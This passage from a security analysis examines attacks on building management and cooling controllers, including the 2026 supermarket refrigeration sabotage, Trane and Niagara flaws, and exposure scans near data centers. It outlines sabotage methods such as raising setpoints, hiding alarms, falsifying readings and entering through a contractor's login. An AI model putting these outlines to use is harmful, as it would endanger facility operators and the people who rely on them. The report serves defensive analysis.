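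It isn't clear who turned the equipment off. The superintendent told Dolan that the right response is to shut down the internet connection to stop the attack from spreading. Doing so could itself have disabled some of these systems. Antipov (2026) writes in *Киберпанк, который мы заслужили* that the attackers had gained access to the heating and the locks, but that there were no reports of locked doors or dangerous temperatures. An operator who disconnects a data center's BMS as a precaution would likewise lose central monitoring of the cooling.

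Attackers also hit refrigeration controllers in roughly 700 French supermarkets that autumn (Kovacs, 2026, *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers*). Cooling equipment can therefore be a target in its own right.

### Johnson Controls: an attack on a supplier

Johnson Controls, one of the largest makers of building automation, cooling and fire-protection equipment, discovered a ransomware attack on its network over the weekend of September 23, 2023. Dark Reading's *Johnson Controls International Disrupted by Major Cyberattack* (2023) reports that the attack disrupted the company's internal IT and that customer portals at two subsidiaries, Simplex and York, displayed outage messages. The company later confirmed that the intruders had stolen data. According to SecurityWeek, a group called Dark Angels claimed to have taken 27 terabytes. The group reportedly demanded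 $51 million.

The September 2023 ransomware attack on Johnson Controls reduced the company's net income by $27 million in the last three months of that year, after insurance payments, according to the company filing quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Johnson Controls Lost $27M and Corporate Data in September Ransomware Attack*. That figure includes lost and deferred revenue as well as the cost of the response. News reports often give it as the cost of the attack, but it covers only those three months.

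None of these accounts describes an attacker operating equipment in a customer's building, so the case is a compromise of a supplier, not a BMS. The danger to customers came from the information the supplier held about them. US Department of Homeland Security officials tried to find out whether the stolen data included floor plans of the department's buildings, according to BeyondMachines' *Johnson Controls reports data breach after severe ransomware attack*. Similar documents for a data center could show an intruder which pumps and chillers serve which hall, and any customer passwords the supplier held would be even more useful.

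### Recent flaws in Niagara and Trane controllers

The attackers of 2012 could reach Niagara from anywhere and needed little else. In 2025, Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for OT networks, found flaws in the same platform that are harder to exploit. Nozomi's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Tridium Niagara Framework* describes 13 flaws, which Tridium grouped into ten catalog entries. An attacker who combined two of them could take full control of a Niagara device and everything it manages.

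The attack works only if the attacker is already inside the network and can intercept traffic to and from the device. The owner must also have set Niagara to send its logs across the network unencrypted, which triggers a warning on the security dashboard, and an administrator must open a link that the attacker has prepared. A carefully run network would probably not meet all these conditions, but one that nobody has checked since installation may well meet them.

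The most severe of the ten vulnerabilities scored 7.7 out of 10. Tridium's *Update Your Niagara Software to Address Several Vulnerabilities* (2025) announced that corrected software was available for one version and would follow shortly for two others. Tridium urged customers on unsupported versions, such as the Niagara AX generation that Google had used, to move to a supported one. Tridium says customers use its products in data centers, but neither company shows that any particular data center was vulnerable.

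In its publicity, Claroty linked its work on the Trane Tracer SC+, a controller that supervises heating and cooling equipment, more directly to data centers. Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) presents the controller as one of two types of equipment used "primarily in data centers", but it is a general building product, and Claroty does not say how many data centers use it.

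The most serious of the Trane device's five flaws lets an outsider calculate the correct response to a login challenge without knowing any secret, and gain full control of the device. The flaw is in a remote service meant for Trane's technicians. Claroty's *Turning Up the Heat* acknowledges that this service is off by default and that the attack works only when it is on. The owner's exposure therefore depends partly on whether a technician enabled the service and forgot to disable it.

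An attacker can exploit two other flaws with only network access to the controller's web interface. One lets the attacker crash the main server program, and the other reveals details of the controller and the equipment connected to it. Claroty says the second flaw also lets an outsider communicate with that equipment. CISA's *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026) mentions only the disclosure of information, and scores the flaw at 5.8 on the assumption that an attacker can't use it to change anything. Claroty describes no test in which it sent commands to a chiller or fan this way, so CISA's narrower account seems right.

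Trane fixed these three flaws in version 6.3, released on March 1, 2026. The other two involve passwords and encryption keys built into the software. Trane handled the passwords by tightening security in its cloud service, and told customers directly about measures for the keys. CISA knew of no attacks using any of the five flaws when it published its advisory on March 12.

### What control of a BMS would allow

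BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* describes a data center outage that began with an insecure BMS, but the account is best read as an invented example, perhaps assembled from real ones. BRG, a consulting firm whose services include cybersecurity and business insurance claims, calls it a "case study-style scenario" and names no operator, place or date. The account nevertheless includes details of the kind found in a real investigation, such as a "post-incident review", and concludes that such attacks are "not theoretical". The public record lacks a case like this, and BRG's account can't count as evidence that such an attack has happened.

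The scenario still reasonably illustrates what an intruder might try. A criminal steals a maintenance technician's password and uses it to enter the building management system. They suppress alerts, gradually reduce the cooling in one server hall and falsify the readings that operators see. Within forty minutes the racks exceed their temperature limits, and the servers slow down and switch themselves off. The backup cooling doesn't start, and safety interlocks cut power to the room. Customers lose service for about three hours.

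Changing a setpoint is the least noticeable part of an attack on a building management system. If an intruder raises the target for the cooling water from 20 °C to 35 °C, the controller closes valves or slows machines until the water reaches 35 °C. The equipment is still working properly, so this does not trigger alarms for equipment faults. Turning off chillers or pumps works faster but is easier to notice. To make either attack last, an intruder must also disable the temperature alarms, change their limits or falsify the readings they use.

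Falsified readings are technically plausible. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* describes laboratory tests in which Claroty's researchers made a refrigeration controller display a false temperature. In a separate test, they stopped its cooling fans while the display continued to show the true temperature. Hiding overheating in a data hall would be harder, because servers have their own temperature sensors and normally report the readings over the IT network. An intruder confined to the BMS can't alter those readings, but the facilities staff who could restart the cooling may not be monitoring them.

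### What local controllers and manual operation prevent

An attacker could crash a BMS, for example by stopping the main server program on the Trane controller. Well-designed local controllers would then keep the chillers and air handlers running on their last or safe settings, so the hall can stay cool even though operators can no longer monitor the plant.

Local controllers give less protection against an intruder who sends them valid commands. Engineers can program them to reject setpoints outside a safe range, which would stop the jump to 35 °C if the designers had set the limit below that. A chiller also has built-in pressure and temperature limits that the BMS normally can't override, but these protect the chiller by shutting it down, which doesn't keep the servers cool. The servers depend on their own protective shutdown, which is why BRG's scenario ends in an outage with no physical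 damage.

Staff can also bypass the BMS, since pumps and fans often have a switch for manual control. In BRG's scenario, the facilities team restores cooling this way. For this to work, someone has to be on site, know that the BMS screens are wrong and reach the equipment in time. BRG recommends temperature sensors that the BMS doesn't control, which would help staff recognize when the screens are wrong.

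The KNX attackers erased the local devices themselves, so the building wasn't protected by its lack of a central system. Only the breakers still worked, and they could switch the lights but couldn't replace the programmed control of heating and ventilation. A data center can prepare for the same attack by keeping offline copies of its controller programs and practicing how to run the cooling plant without those programs.

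## The refrigeration-controller attacks of autumn 2026 and vendor remote access

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets. A second wave hit shops in other European countries three weeks later. No data center is among the known victims, but these attacks are the closest precedent for a mass attack on cooling. Earlier intruders had altered the temperature in one building at a time, and the FrostyGoop malware had cut off heating, not cooling, in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in 2024.

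### The first wave in France

Ice builds up on a freezer's cooling coil, so the controller regularly pauses the cooling and defrosts the coil, often with an electric heater. According to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by French cyber and intelligence agencies, the attackers set the defrost temperature very high, which spoiled large amounts of stock and started fires in at least 15 cases. The report doesn't give a cause for the fires, but it is plausible that heaters ran much longer than they were designed to and started them.

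*Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d'Intermarché* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports a defrost setting of 50 °C in some cases and a loss of more than €200,000 at one store in Haguenau. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) puts the total losses in the millions of euros. According to *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026), the French finance minister said the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets. The victims also included several small butchers, a slaughterhouse and some food factories.

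The main target was the AK-SM and AK-SC series of controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, which supervise a store's refrigeration much as a BMS supervises a building. Operators use them to change setpoints, check alarms and configure equipment remotely, according to *Refrigeration as Critical Infrastructure* (Doriane, 2026), an article from ONYPHE, which sells data from internet scans. The controllers can also coordinate heating and air-conditioning controllers, according to IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026).

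The attacks involved controllers from Dixell, a brand of the manufacturer Copeland, as well as Danfoss. *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) reported on October 14 that at least two French supermarkets with Dixell controllers also had trouble with their food stocks. The same attackers interfered with Schneider Electric equipment at small French hydroelectric plants, with effects that CERT-FR calls moderate.

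On October 12, CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency response team, issued the alert *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026). CERT-FR told owners to disconnect the controllers from the internet or restrict access to them. Owners who suspected a break-in were to reset the device to its factory state, install all updates, change its passwords and keys, check its user accounts and reconfigure it from the beginning. This is much more work than correcting the temperature, but an intruder may have left behind an account or changed other settings unnoticed. Reconfiguring the device also requires a record of the original settings, which a shop may not have kept.

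### The second wave in November

The next wave reached shops on November 2. Early reports listed six or seven affected countries, and *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) later reported at least 11, with British meat suppliers among the victims. A Swedish supermarket found its refrigeration units set to 50 °C. A butcher in Athens told local television that one unit was set to 150 °C. A technician needed about two hours to regain control, staff disconnected the units from Wi-Fi, and the owner said the meat was unharmed.

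On the night of November 1, attackers also changed the settings of cold storage units that held plasma for transfusions at France's national blood service. The French weekly *Le Canard Enchaîné* reported that they had targeted Coolworld, a contractor that maintains the equipment, and raised the temperature setting from about −30 °C to 110 °C. A technician noticed the temperature rising that night. The Health Ministry said the incident had no operational consequences. James points out that the public accounts don't show who attacked Coolworld or whether they used the same method as the supermarket attackers.

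Some reports confuse these settings with actual temperatures. Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, describes cold rooms turned to a "boiling temperature of 110°C", but a freezer room is very unlikely to have a heater powerful enough to reach that temperature. The figure mainly shows that the controller accepted a setting no freezer could need.

On November 5, CISA, the FBI and three US government departments published a fact sheet about attacks on refrigeration worldwide. They listed authentication bypasses, code injection and weak configuration as ways in, but didn't name a manufacturer or attacker. Most of their advice resembles CERT-FR's. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) reports that they also recommended reasonable limits on setpoints, with an alarm when anyone goes outside them. Such limits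 work even against an intruder with a valid password, unless the intruder can change them too.

Owners or suppliers seem to have acted quickly. Coker reports that Censys, the internet-mapping company, found 53 percent fewer of the affected Danfoss and Copeland controllers reachable from the internet by November 5. That count measures only exposure, and a controller that has gone offline may still contain the intruder's changes.

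### Did the attackers use flaws that researchers had already found?

Claroty had studied Danfoss controllers before the attacks. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) reports that CISA published an advisory on three flaws in the controllers in 2025, and that Claroty later showed a compromised controller could switch off the cooling while reporting normal temperatures to staff. Claroty also counted more than 2,700 of the devices on the open internet.

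Martin's summary may merge two results, because Refindustry describes the false display and the stopped fans as separate tests. An attacker with full control of the device could combine them with little extra work. That would be the most dangerous version of the attack, because the first warning would be the spoiled food.

None of the accounts of the autumn attacks describes false readings of this sort, and at the blood service the rising temperature alerted the technician. It is also uncertain whether the attackers used the flaws in the advisory. Danfoss did not immediately answer Martin's request for comment. The next day, it said publicly that it was in close contact with affected customers (Everitt, 2026, *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack*), which doesn't establish whether those flaws were used.

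The attackers may not have needed a software flaw in every case. CERT-FR named none in its alert, and said only that exposing a management page to the internet is contrary to good practice. A default password on such a page would have been enough. But French media reported that the attackers had concentrated on older Danfoss software, which would make more sense if they were exploiting a flaw that later versions had fixed.

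### France's case against Iran

On November 9, France formally blamed Iran for the October attack. Its Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and the intelligence services, named the attacker as Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. US agencies have identified this unit with CyberAv3ngers, a group they link to attacks on controllers at American water utilities in 2023.

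CERT-FR's report gives four pieces of evidence. The attackers used the same servers and network addresses to survey Schneider Electric equipment during the same period, with techniques the agencies associate with Shahid Kaveh. They found targets with a scanning tool the unit regularly uses. A propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicized the attack on October 13, and investigators found traces of Farsi in the attackers' systems.

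The shared infrastructure is the strongest of these, because many other people use the same scanning tool, an outlet can publicize an attack that its patrons had no part in, and an intruder can plant traces of a language. The published report doesn't include the technical data behind the infrastructure link, so outsiders have to rely on the agencies' judgment. That judgment fits the unit's history. Shahid Kaveh had claimed a sabotage campaign in March and April 2026 that included Israeli refrigeration equipment, and the agencies saw the unit surveying industrial controllers in France that April. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) describes further probing shortly before the attacks.

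French prosecutors have opened a judicial investigation and requested international arrest warrants, and the foreign minister said France would seek European sanctions. Martin reports that Iran had not responded by that evening and routinely denies such operations. AsiaOne's *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) ranks the October attack among the most disruptive cyberattacks of the Iran war, which began in February.

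ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques contre des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) notes that the accusation does not cover the November attacks in other European countries. The same unit may have carried out those attacks, or someone else may have read about the first wave and copied it.

### Why suppliers stay connected

A company that maintains hundreds of chillers can't send an engineer every time one of them raises an alarm. With a permanent connection, its staff can read the fault from an office, then adjust the machine or send someone with the right part. UPS suppliers monitor battery condition in much the same way, and the firm that installed a BMS often keeps an account to correct the control programs later. Owners get faster repairs and need fewer in-house specialists. Some service contracts promise response times that the supplier could hardly meet without remote access.

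The risks depend on how the supplier connects. Doriane describes two web-based arrangements for the Danfoss controllers. In one, each retailer hosts its own management page, so hundreds of owners have to protect their pages, and some will fail. In the other, Danfoss hosts a central service for its customers. Danfoss can probably protect that service better than hundreds of shops can protect their own pages, but an intruder who broke into it might reach many customers at once. The cloud link in the Smart-UPS and the technicians' service in the Trane controller involve similar trade-offs.

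A contractor's on-call technician may have to connect to any customer's plant, so it is convenient for the firm to give its technicians one shared account, sometimes with the same password at every site. A plant's owner then can't tell who logged in, and a former employee may still know the password. A single infected laptop at the contractor could give an attacker access to all of its customers' plants.

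The best-known breach through a contractor happened at Target, the American retailer, in 2013. Criminals stole login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, and used them to enter Target's network. They then moved to the payment systems and stole about 40 million card numbers, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The attackers who breached Target got in with a password from its supplier Fazio and did not touch the refrigeration. Fazio said that it used its connection only for billing, contracts and project management, and that it did not remotely control Target's cooling. The common account of hackers getting in through the air conditioning is therefore misleading. The breach shows that a small supplier's password can let attackers into a large company's network when that network has too few internal barriers. To sabotage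 cooling, an attacker would have to get from business systems to the controllers, unless the contractor's login led directly to the plant.

### Limiting a contractor's access

The owner can keep the connection closed until a technician asks for it, then open it for a few hours to one machine. Each technician should have a personal account with a second login factor, such as a hardware key, and should connect through an intermediate computer that the owner controls and that records the session. With these measures, a stolen password alone is of little use. They don't help against an intruder who can reach the controller by another route and bypass its authentication.

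The supplier often needs only readings, such as temperatures and fault codes. Equipment that physically passes data in only one direction can send these out of the building without letting any command back in. This gives strong protection, but someone on site has to carry out any repair or open a separate connection so the supplier can do it.

Restricting access to known network addresses offers weaker protection. CERT-FR suggested it as a first, temporary measure, and advised owners of compromised controllers to allow connections only from their service providers. That would have kept out strangers scanning the internet, but not someone inside a service provider's network. If the attackers reached the blood service's freezers through Coolworld's own connection, which nobody has established, this restriction would not have stopped them.

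All of these measures slow the response when a chiller fails at night and the person who approves connections is asleep. Owners who find the procedure too slow tend to leave the connection open. A data center with staff on duty around the clock can keep it closed more easily than a supermarket can.

### How far the comparison with data centers holds

A supermarket's refrigeration controller and a data center's BMS do similar jobs, and both often depend on outside contractors. Experts cited by Euronews warn that similar vulnerabilities could put data center infrastructure at risk. The weaknesses are similar, but the attackers in France had an easier task because they did not need to hit any particular store. They could attack any controllers of a common model that they could reach, even if 93 percent of supermarkets escaped.

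A saboteur who wants to stop a particular AI project has to get into one of a few buildings. The cooling plants there are often custom-designed, and large operators seldom connect the controllers directly to the internet. A saboteur is therefore more likely to get in with a contractor's login, which may come with knowledge of the plant, than by scanning for exposed controllers. Compromising a contractor would also be the closest equivalent of the French attack, because one firm may maintain chillers for several data center operators.

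Data centers have far less time to respond than businesses that store frozen food. Frozen food has to absorb a lot of heat before it thaws, and the butcher in Athens lost nothing in two hours. A hall of densely packed accelerators can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling, so a two-hour recovery would almost certainly mean an outage. Staff who can run the plant by hand may shorten the outage, and spare chillers help unless a single controller controls them all.

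The lasting damage might still be smaller, because accelerators that shut down in time can restart when cooling returns, while spoiled meat cannot be recovered. Fires like those in France are also less likely in a data center, since cooling equipment that never drops below freezing does not need defrost heaters. Some air handlers do contain electric heaters for humidity control, and the French fires are a good reason to ensure those heaters have cutouts that work without the networked controller.

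Limits on setpoints should be easier to apply in a data center than in a shop. A freezer controller has to allow for defrosting, but a data hall's cooling water should stay close to its design temperature, so engineers can set much narrower limits. An intruder could still order the pumps to stop, because setpoint limits don't block that command. Preventing that requires a separate rule, such as programming the local controller not to stop the last running pump while the servers are drawing power.

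## Exposure scans and break-ins at data center operators

Two surveys from 2026 give very different impressions of how easily outsiders can reach data center controllers. TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* reports 6,300 industrial and building controllers open to the internet near 1,063 American data centers. Claroty examined equipment inside large data centers and found that little of it is directly online. Both companies sell products that find exposed devices.

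The results don't conflict. TrendAI counted devices in the surrounding area, and most of them probably have nothing to do with a data center.

### TrendAI's count from outside

TrendAI took the data centers' locations from a Business Insider investigation based on permits and utility filings. It then used Shodan, a public search engine for internet-connected devices, to look within one kilometer of each site for equipment running BACnet, Modbus, Niagara's own protocol or similar control languages. The search returned 73,847 records. After TrendAI removed duplicates, decoys and ordinary web servers, 6,300 remained, at 3,991 internet addresses. TrendAI didn't connect to any of the devices itself.

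BACnet and Niagara devices made up 81 percent of the results. An attack on data center cooling could target such devices, but ordinary offices also use them to control heating and lighting.

It is difficult to know where the devices are. Location databases usually place an internet address where the internet provider registered it, often at a city center. TrendAI's 6,300 results share only 82 locations, and 15 of these account for 92 percent of the results. In TrendAI's example, a controller in a Manhattan office and another in a Bronx warehouse could both appear at City Hall. A data center within a kilometer of one of these locations therefore counts as having exposed devices nearby, even if the devices are on the other side of the city.

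TrendAI acknowledges that it can't match the devices to buildings. An office's ventilation controller is of no use to someone trying to overheat a data hall unless the two buildings share a network, and the scan provides no evidence that they do. This makes it hard to accept TrendAI's argument that the uncertainty strengthens its finding because an attacker would come across the devices anyway. TrendAI also calls its total a lower bound because its list omits smaller data centers, but this would follow only if the devices it counted belonged to data centers. Even by this generous count, 963 of the 1,063 sites had no exposed device within the radius.

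Sixteen devices from Vertiv and its Liebert brand are better evidence, since both names are closely associated with data center power and cooling. But hospitals and offices also buy such equipment for their server rooms, so these devices may not be in commercial data centers either.

Most of the devices were on business internet connections, not data center networks. According to TrendAI, one possible explanation is that facilities teams install separate lines for their controllers, outside the firewalls that protect the servers. Such lines would be dangerous because the operator's security staff might not know about them. But the devices would also be likely to use business connections if they were in shops and offices.

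TrendAI links 964 of the results to known flaws with severity scores of 9.0 or higher, based on the product and version information the devices disclose, but it didn't test whether an attack would work. It also counts about 1,370 Niagara devices as vulnerable to the attack that Nozomi Networks described in 2025, though version numbers can't show whether a device meets the other conditions for that attack.

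### Are newer data centers more exposed?

TrendAI found exposed devices near newer data centers more often than near older ones. Of the 327 data centers that received their first permit in 2021 or later, 43 (13.1 percent) had exposed devices nearby, compared with 13 of the 266 (4.9 percent) from before 2010. TrendAI suggests that companies rushing to build for AI leave default settings and remote access in place. If so, the sites most likely to hold accelerators would also be the easiest to attack.

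The figures can't establish this, because they depend on how many data centers stand near one of the 82 points. A dozen new data centers built around one point would all count as exposed, even if every device mapped there belonged to someone else. The rise may therefore reflect where companies build rather than how carefully. A standard significance test would also make the difference look more certain than it is, because it would treat sites near the same point as independent.

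Among sites with any exposed devices nearby, older data centers had an average of 85.7, compared with 49.1 for the newest. One explanation TrendAI offers is that older data centers are in areas with more commercial buildings, whose devices may add to the count.

Its account of rushed construction is still plausible. To test it, researchers would need to match devices to buildings, for example through records of who uses each internet address, and then compare old and new sites run by the same operators.

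### Claroty's count from inside

Claroty analyzed more than 750,000 devices at some of the world's largest data centers. It classified 174,577 as data center infrastructure, such as power, cooling and fire-protection equipment, and found 993 of these directly exposed to the internet. Claroty reports this share as 0.4 percent, but 993 is almost 0.6 percent of 174,577.

Claroty doesn't explain how it chose the facilities. It sells software that inventories devices on a network, so the data probably come from its customers. Operators who pay for such software may protect their equipment better than others, in which case the rate of exposure across the industry would be higher.

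The figures vary by type of equipment:

| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed | One hop from an exposed system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19.5%) |
| PDUs | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41.1%) |
| Heating, ventilation and cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (32.6%) |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (13.8%) |

TrendAI's larger number is compatible with these low rates. Even if all 6,300 of its results were inside the 1,063 data centers, they would average about six per site. The Argonne design for 100 megawatts of computing has 680 generators, UPS modules and PDUs, not counting cooling equipment. Six exposed devices would be a small share of the equipment at a site that size, though one could be enough for an intruder if it were the BMS.

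Claroty's percentage is also an average. Applied to the Argonne design, it would put about four of the 680 units on the internet, but a few carelessly run sites may account for most of the exposure while many others have none. Claroty doesn't publish results for individual sites.

### What "one hop away" implies

Claroty is more concerned about the 32,157 infrastructure devices, 18 percent of the total, that communicate with a system making risky outbound connections to the internet. For example, a DCIM server might read the power use of every PDU in a hall and also download updates from its maker's website. If Claroty considered that connection risky, all of those PDUs would be one hop away from it. Such setups might explain why PDUs have the highest share, though Claroty doesn't give a reason.

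To exploit an outbound connection, an attacker would first have to take over the server, perhaps with a stolen password or a malicious update. The server would also need permission to switch the PDUs, and a firewall between them might block its commands. Claroty did not test how many of the 32,157 devices an attacker could control, so the figure is best treated as a count of devices whose connections are worth checking.

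An intruder who can reach a device may find it easy to compromise. According to Claroty, 88 percent of building management devices and 86 percent of UPS units communicate over insecure protocols. Only about 1 percent of each have a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited, but insecure protocols may let an intruder attack a device without such a flaw.

A device more than one hop away isn't necessarily safe either, because an intruder can move through several systems in turn. Claroty says many building management systems are on "flat" networks, which have few internal barriers. The consequences also depend on the equipment. For example, an intruder who controls a power meter could usually falsify its readings but not cut the power.

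### How far intruders have got at operators

Surveys of operators are a poor guide to how often attackers break in. In Uptime Institute's *Cyber incidents are common* (2024), three in four operators reported a cyber incident in the previous three years, but the survey counted any disruption involving cybersecurity, whether or not anyone attacked. Uptime Institute's *Operators boost cybersecurity efforts, but more work is needed* (2024) reports that software and network configuration problems were the most frequent cause, so many of the incidents may have been the operators' own mistakes.

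Individual cases are more informative. Intruders have stolen customer logins, documents and personal data from data center operators, but no operator or government has publicly confirmed that the intruders reached power or cooling controls in any of the cases below. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company may not know about such access or may prefer not to find out. Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025) cites an anonymous source who said outside lawyers at two large American telecom companies had told security staff not to look for signs of one Chinese espionage group.

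### Customer logins at GDS and ST Telemedia

In 2021, hackers obtained email addresses and passwords for the customer-support websites of two of Asia's largest data center operators, Shanghai-based GDS and Singapore-based ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. About 2,000 customers were affected, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to *Hackers scored data center logins for some of the world's biggest corporations*, a 2023 Bloomberg story carried by The Columbian. The hackers used the passwords to enter the accounts of at least five customers, including China's main foreign exchange and debt trading platform.

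Most of the details come from Resecurity, a security company that says it infiltrated the group. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations*, which doesn't name the operators, says that in one case the hackers probably got in through a vulnerable helpdesk system. They took a list of surveillance cameras and their video stream identifiers and got into an email account that staff used to register visitors. They also looked for customers who had "remote hands", a service in which data center staff work on a customer's servers on request.

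None of this gave the hackers control of the building's power or cooling, but they could have misused the remote hands service by posing as a customer and asking a technician to switch off a server. The damage would normally be limited to that customer's equipment, and staff might call to check an unusual request. Resecurity reports no case in which the hackers tried this.

GDS confirmed that intruders had breached a customer-support website in 2021. ST Telemedia said it had found no evidence that its customer portal was compromised that year. The source of its customers' stolen passwords is unknown. Both companies said the stolen logins posed no risk to customers' IT systems or data. The affected companies did not respond to Resecurity about the cameras, so Resecurity is the only source for the claims about them.

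Resecurity says it warned both operators in September 2021, but they did not start making customers change their passwords until around January 2023. The hackers offered the data for sale that same month. For more than a year, anyone with the stolen passwords could have used any that customers hadn't changed themselves.

### Digital Realty and Salt Typhoon

Digital Realty has more than 300 data centers and lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients. In June 2025, Defense One reported that CISA believed the company might have been compromised by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into major telecom networks to spy on communications. The claim about Digital Realty came from one anonymous source. CISA declined to comment on individual companies, and Digital Realty didn't respond to the reporters.

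American agencies' lists of possible victims didn't always match, so a company's presence on one is weak evidence of a break-in. The same article named Comcast as a likely victim, but Comcast later said its own investigation had found no evidence of any impact from Salt Typhoon (Claims Journal, 2025).

Even if the report about Digital Realty is right, the intruders may have had no interest in the facility controls. An analyst quoted by Defense One worried that they could monitor traffic inside data centers, where it may be less protected than on the open internet. Nobody in the article suggests that the group reached the cooling or power equipment.

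In the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, Digital Realty reported that a breach on January 8, 2025, which it discovered in late April, had affected the personal information of 1,364 people. The notice doesn't link the breach to facility systems or to Salt Typhoon, and the overlap in timing isn't enough to connect it to Salt Typhoon.

### Ransomware and extortion at colocation firms

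Colocation firms rent out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. Ransomware has hit at least two of the largest. CyrusOne said in December 2019 that an attack had disrupted service for six of its managed IT customers, mostly at a New York data center, but had not affected its colocation business. Equinix said in September 2020 that ransomware had affected some of its internal systems while its data centers kept operating. Both accounts come from the companies, but customers would have noticed if whole data halls had lost power or cooling.

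A more recent attack on CyrusOne involved documents that might help a saboteur. In August 2026, the criminal group ShinyHunters demanded $13 million from the company for files it said it had stolen. According to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*, the group claimed to have floor plans, electrical diagrams, records of who held keys and badges, passwords, and documents about the reliability of power and cooling. It did not claim to have reached the controls. CyrusOne had not commented when the article was published.

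ShinyHunters later published data that it said came from the company. Have I Been Pwned's *CyrusOne Data Breach*, an entry in a service that tells people when their details have leaked, describes 373,000 email addresses, support tickets and other information about CyrusOne's operations. It doesn't mention floor plans or electrical diagrams, the most worrying part of the claim, so that part remains unconfirmed.

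If the drawings are real, they would remain useful to an attacker for years, because rearranging switchgear is much harder than replacing a stolen password. They could show an intruder where two supposedly separate power paths meet, but the intruder would still need a way into the control network or the building.

Reports of attackers "taking down" a data center can also describe an attack on its data alone. Data Center Dynamics' *Ukrainian hackers claim takedown of Russian data center* says the group Blackjack claimed to have worked with Ukraine's security service to destroy 300 terabytes of data on OwenCloud.ru's servers. The article doesn't suggest that the attackers interfered with the power or cooling, and the newspaper that first published the claim couldn't verify it.

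### Killnet's claim about UPS devices

Only one of these cases involves claimed access to power equipment. In April 2026, the threat-intelligence company Vecert reported that Killnet, a Russian hacktivist group, had attacked a French data center called STOR and Alpha Technologies, a maker of backup power systems. Killnet claimed access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks, and Vecert said the attackers had also taken energy and monitoring data.

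Claroty repeats Vecert's report and calls the attack a significant breach, but cites no confirmation from Alpha Technologies or STOR. It reproduces images that the attackers presented as proof that they controlled screens showing the status and location of equipment. Such images could show that someone had viewed a monitoring system, but an account that can display a UPS's status may not be able to switch the UPS off. Claroty does not mention the attackers turning off any device.

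It is also unclear how many of the 120,000 devices are in data centers. Alpha is best known for backup power in cable and telecom networks, so many could be in roadside cabinets. If the claim is true, the attackers more likely got in through a monitoring service that many of Alpha's customers share than by breaking into 6,000 networks one at a time. The danger would then depend on whether that service can send commands to the devices or only receive readings from them.

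## The Aurora test and Stuxnet: machines destroyed through their controls

The best evidence that commands alone can wreck heavy machinery comes from outside data centers. In 2007, a US government laboratory ruined a diesel generator in an experiment called the Aurora test. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, was used to sabotage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker destroyed a generator, chiller or pump at a data center.

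### The test in Idaho

In the mid-2000s, US national laboratories staged many demonstrations of hacking into control systems, but these did little to persuade industry executives. In Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020), control-system consultant Joe Weiss gives this as the reason for the Aurora test. Weiss knew the people who ran the test and later worked on a Defense Department program to protect equipment from such attacks. In Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), he adds that Idaho National Laboratory first damaged a small motor in 2006, before the full-scale test in March 2007.

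The target was a 27-ton diesel generator. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) rates it at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, or up to 3.8 megawatts. Data center generators are of similar size: the Argonne design has one for every 2.5 megawatts of computing. The test lasted three minutes and took almost a year to plan, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, an article based on files that the Department of Homeland Security released. The engineers expected the attack to work. The Langner Group's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) quotes the project lead as recalling that those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator".

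A protective relay monitors voltage and current and opens a breaker when it detects a fault. The researchers used a laptop to make a relay repeatedly disconnect the generator from the grid and reconnect it after it had drifted out of step. Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, counts more than a dozen jolts, with reported torque (twisting force) up to five times normal. Pieces flew off the coupling between the engine and the generator, and the room filled with smoke. Weiss reports damage to 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders. The engine was beyond repair, and its owners sold it for scrap.

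CNN's *Mouse click could plunge city into darkness, experts say* (2007) made the test public. In its video, the generator shakes, smokes and stops. Waltman writes that the generator blew up, which is more dramatic than what the video shows.

### Why an out-of-step connection is so violent

The voltage of the American grid rises and falls 60 times a second, and a connected generator turns in step with it. When a breaker disconnects the generator, its engine keeps driving it without the grid's load to resist the motion. The generator speeds up, and its voltage moves ahead of the grid's. Engineers express this lead as an angle, δ, with 360 degrees for a full cycle.

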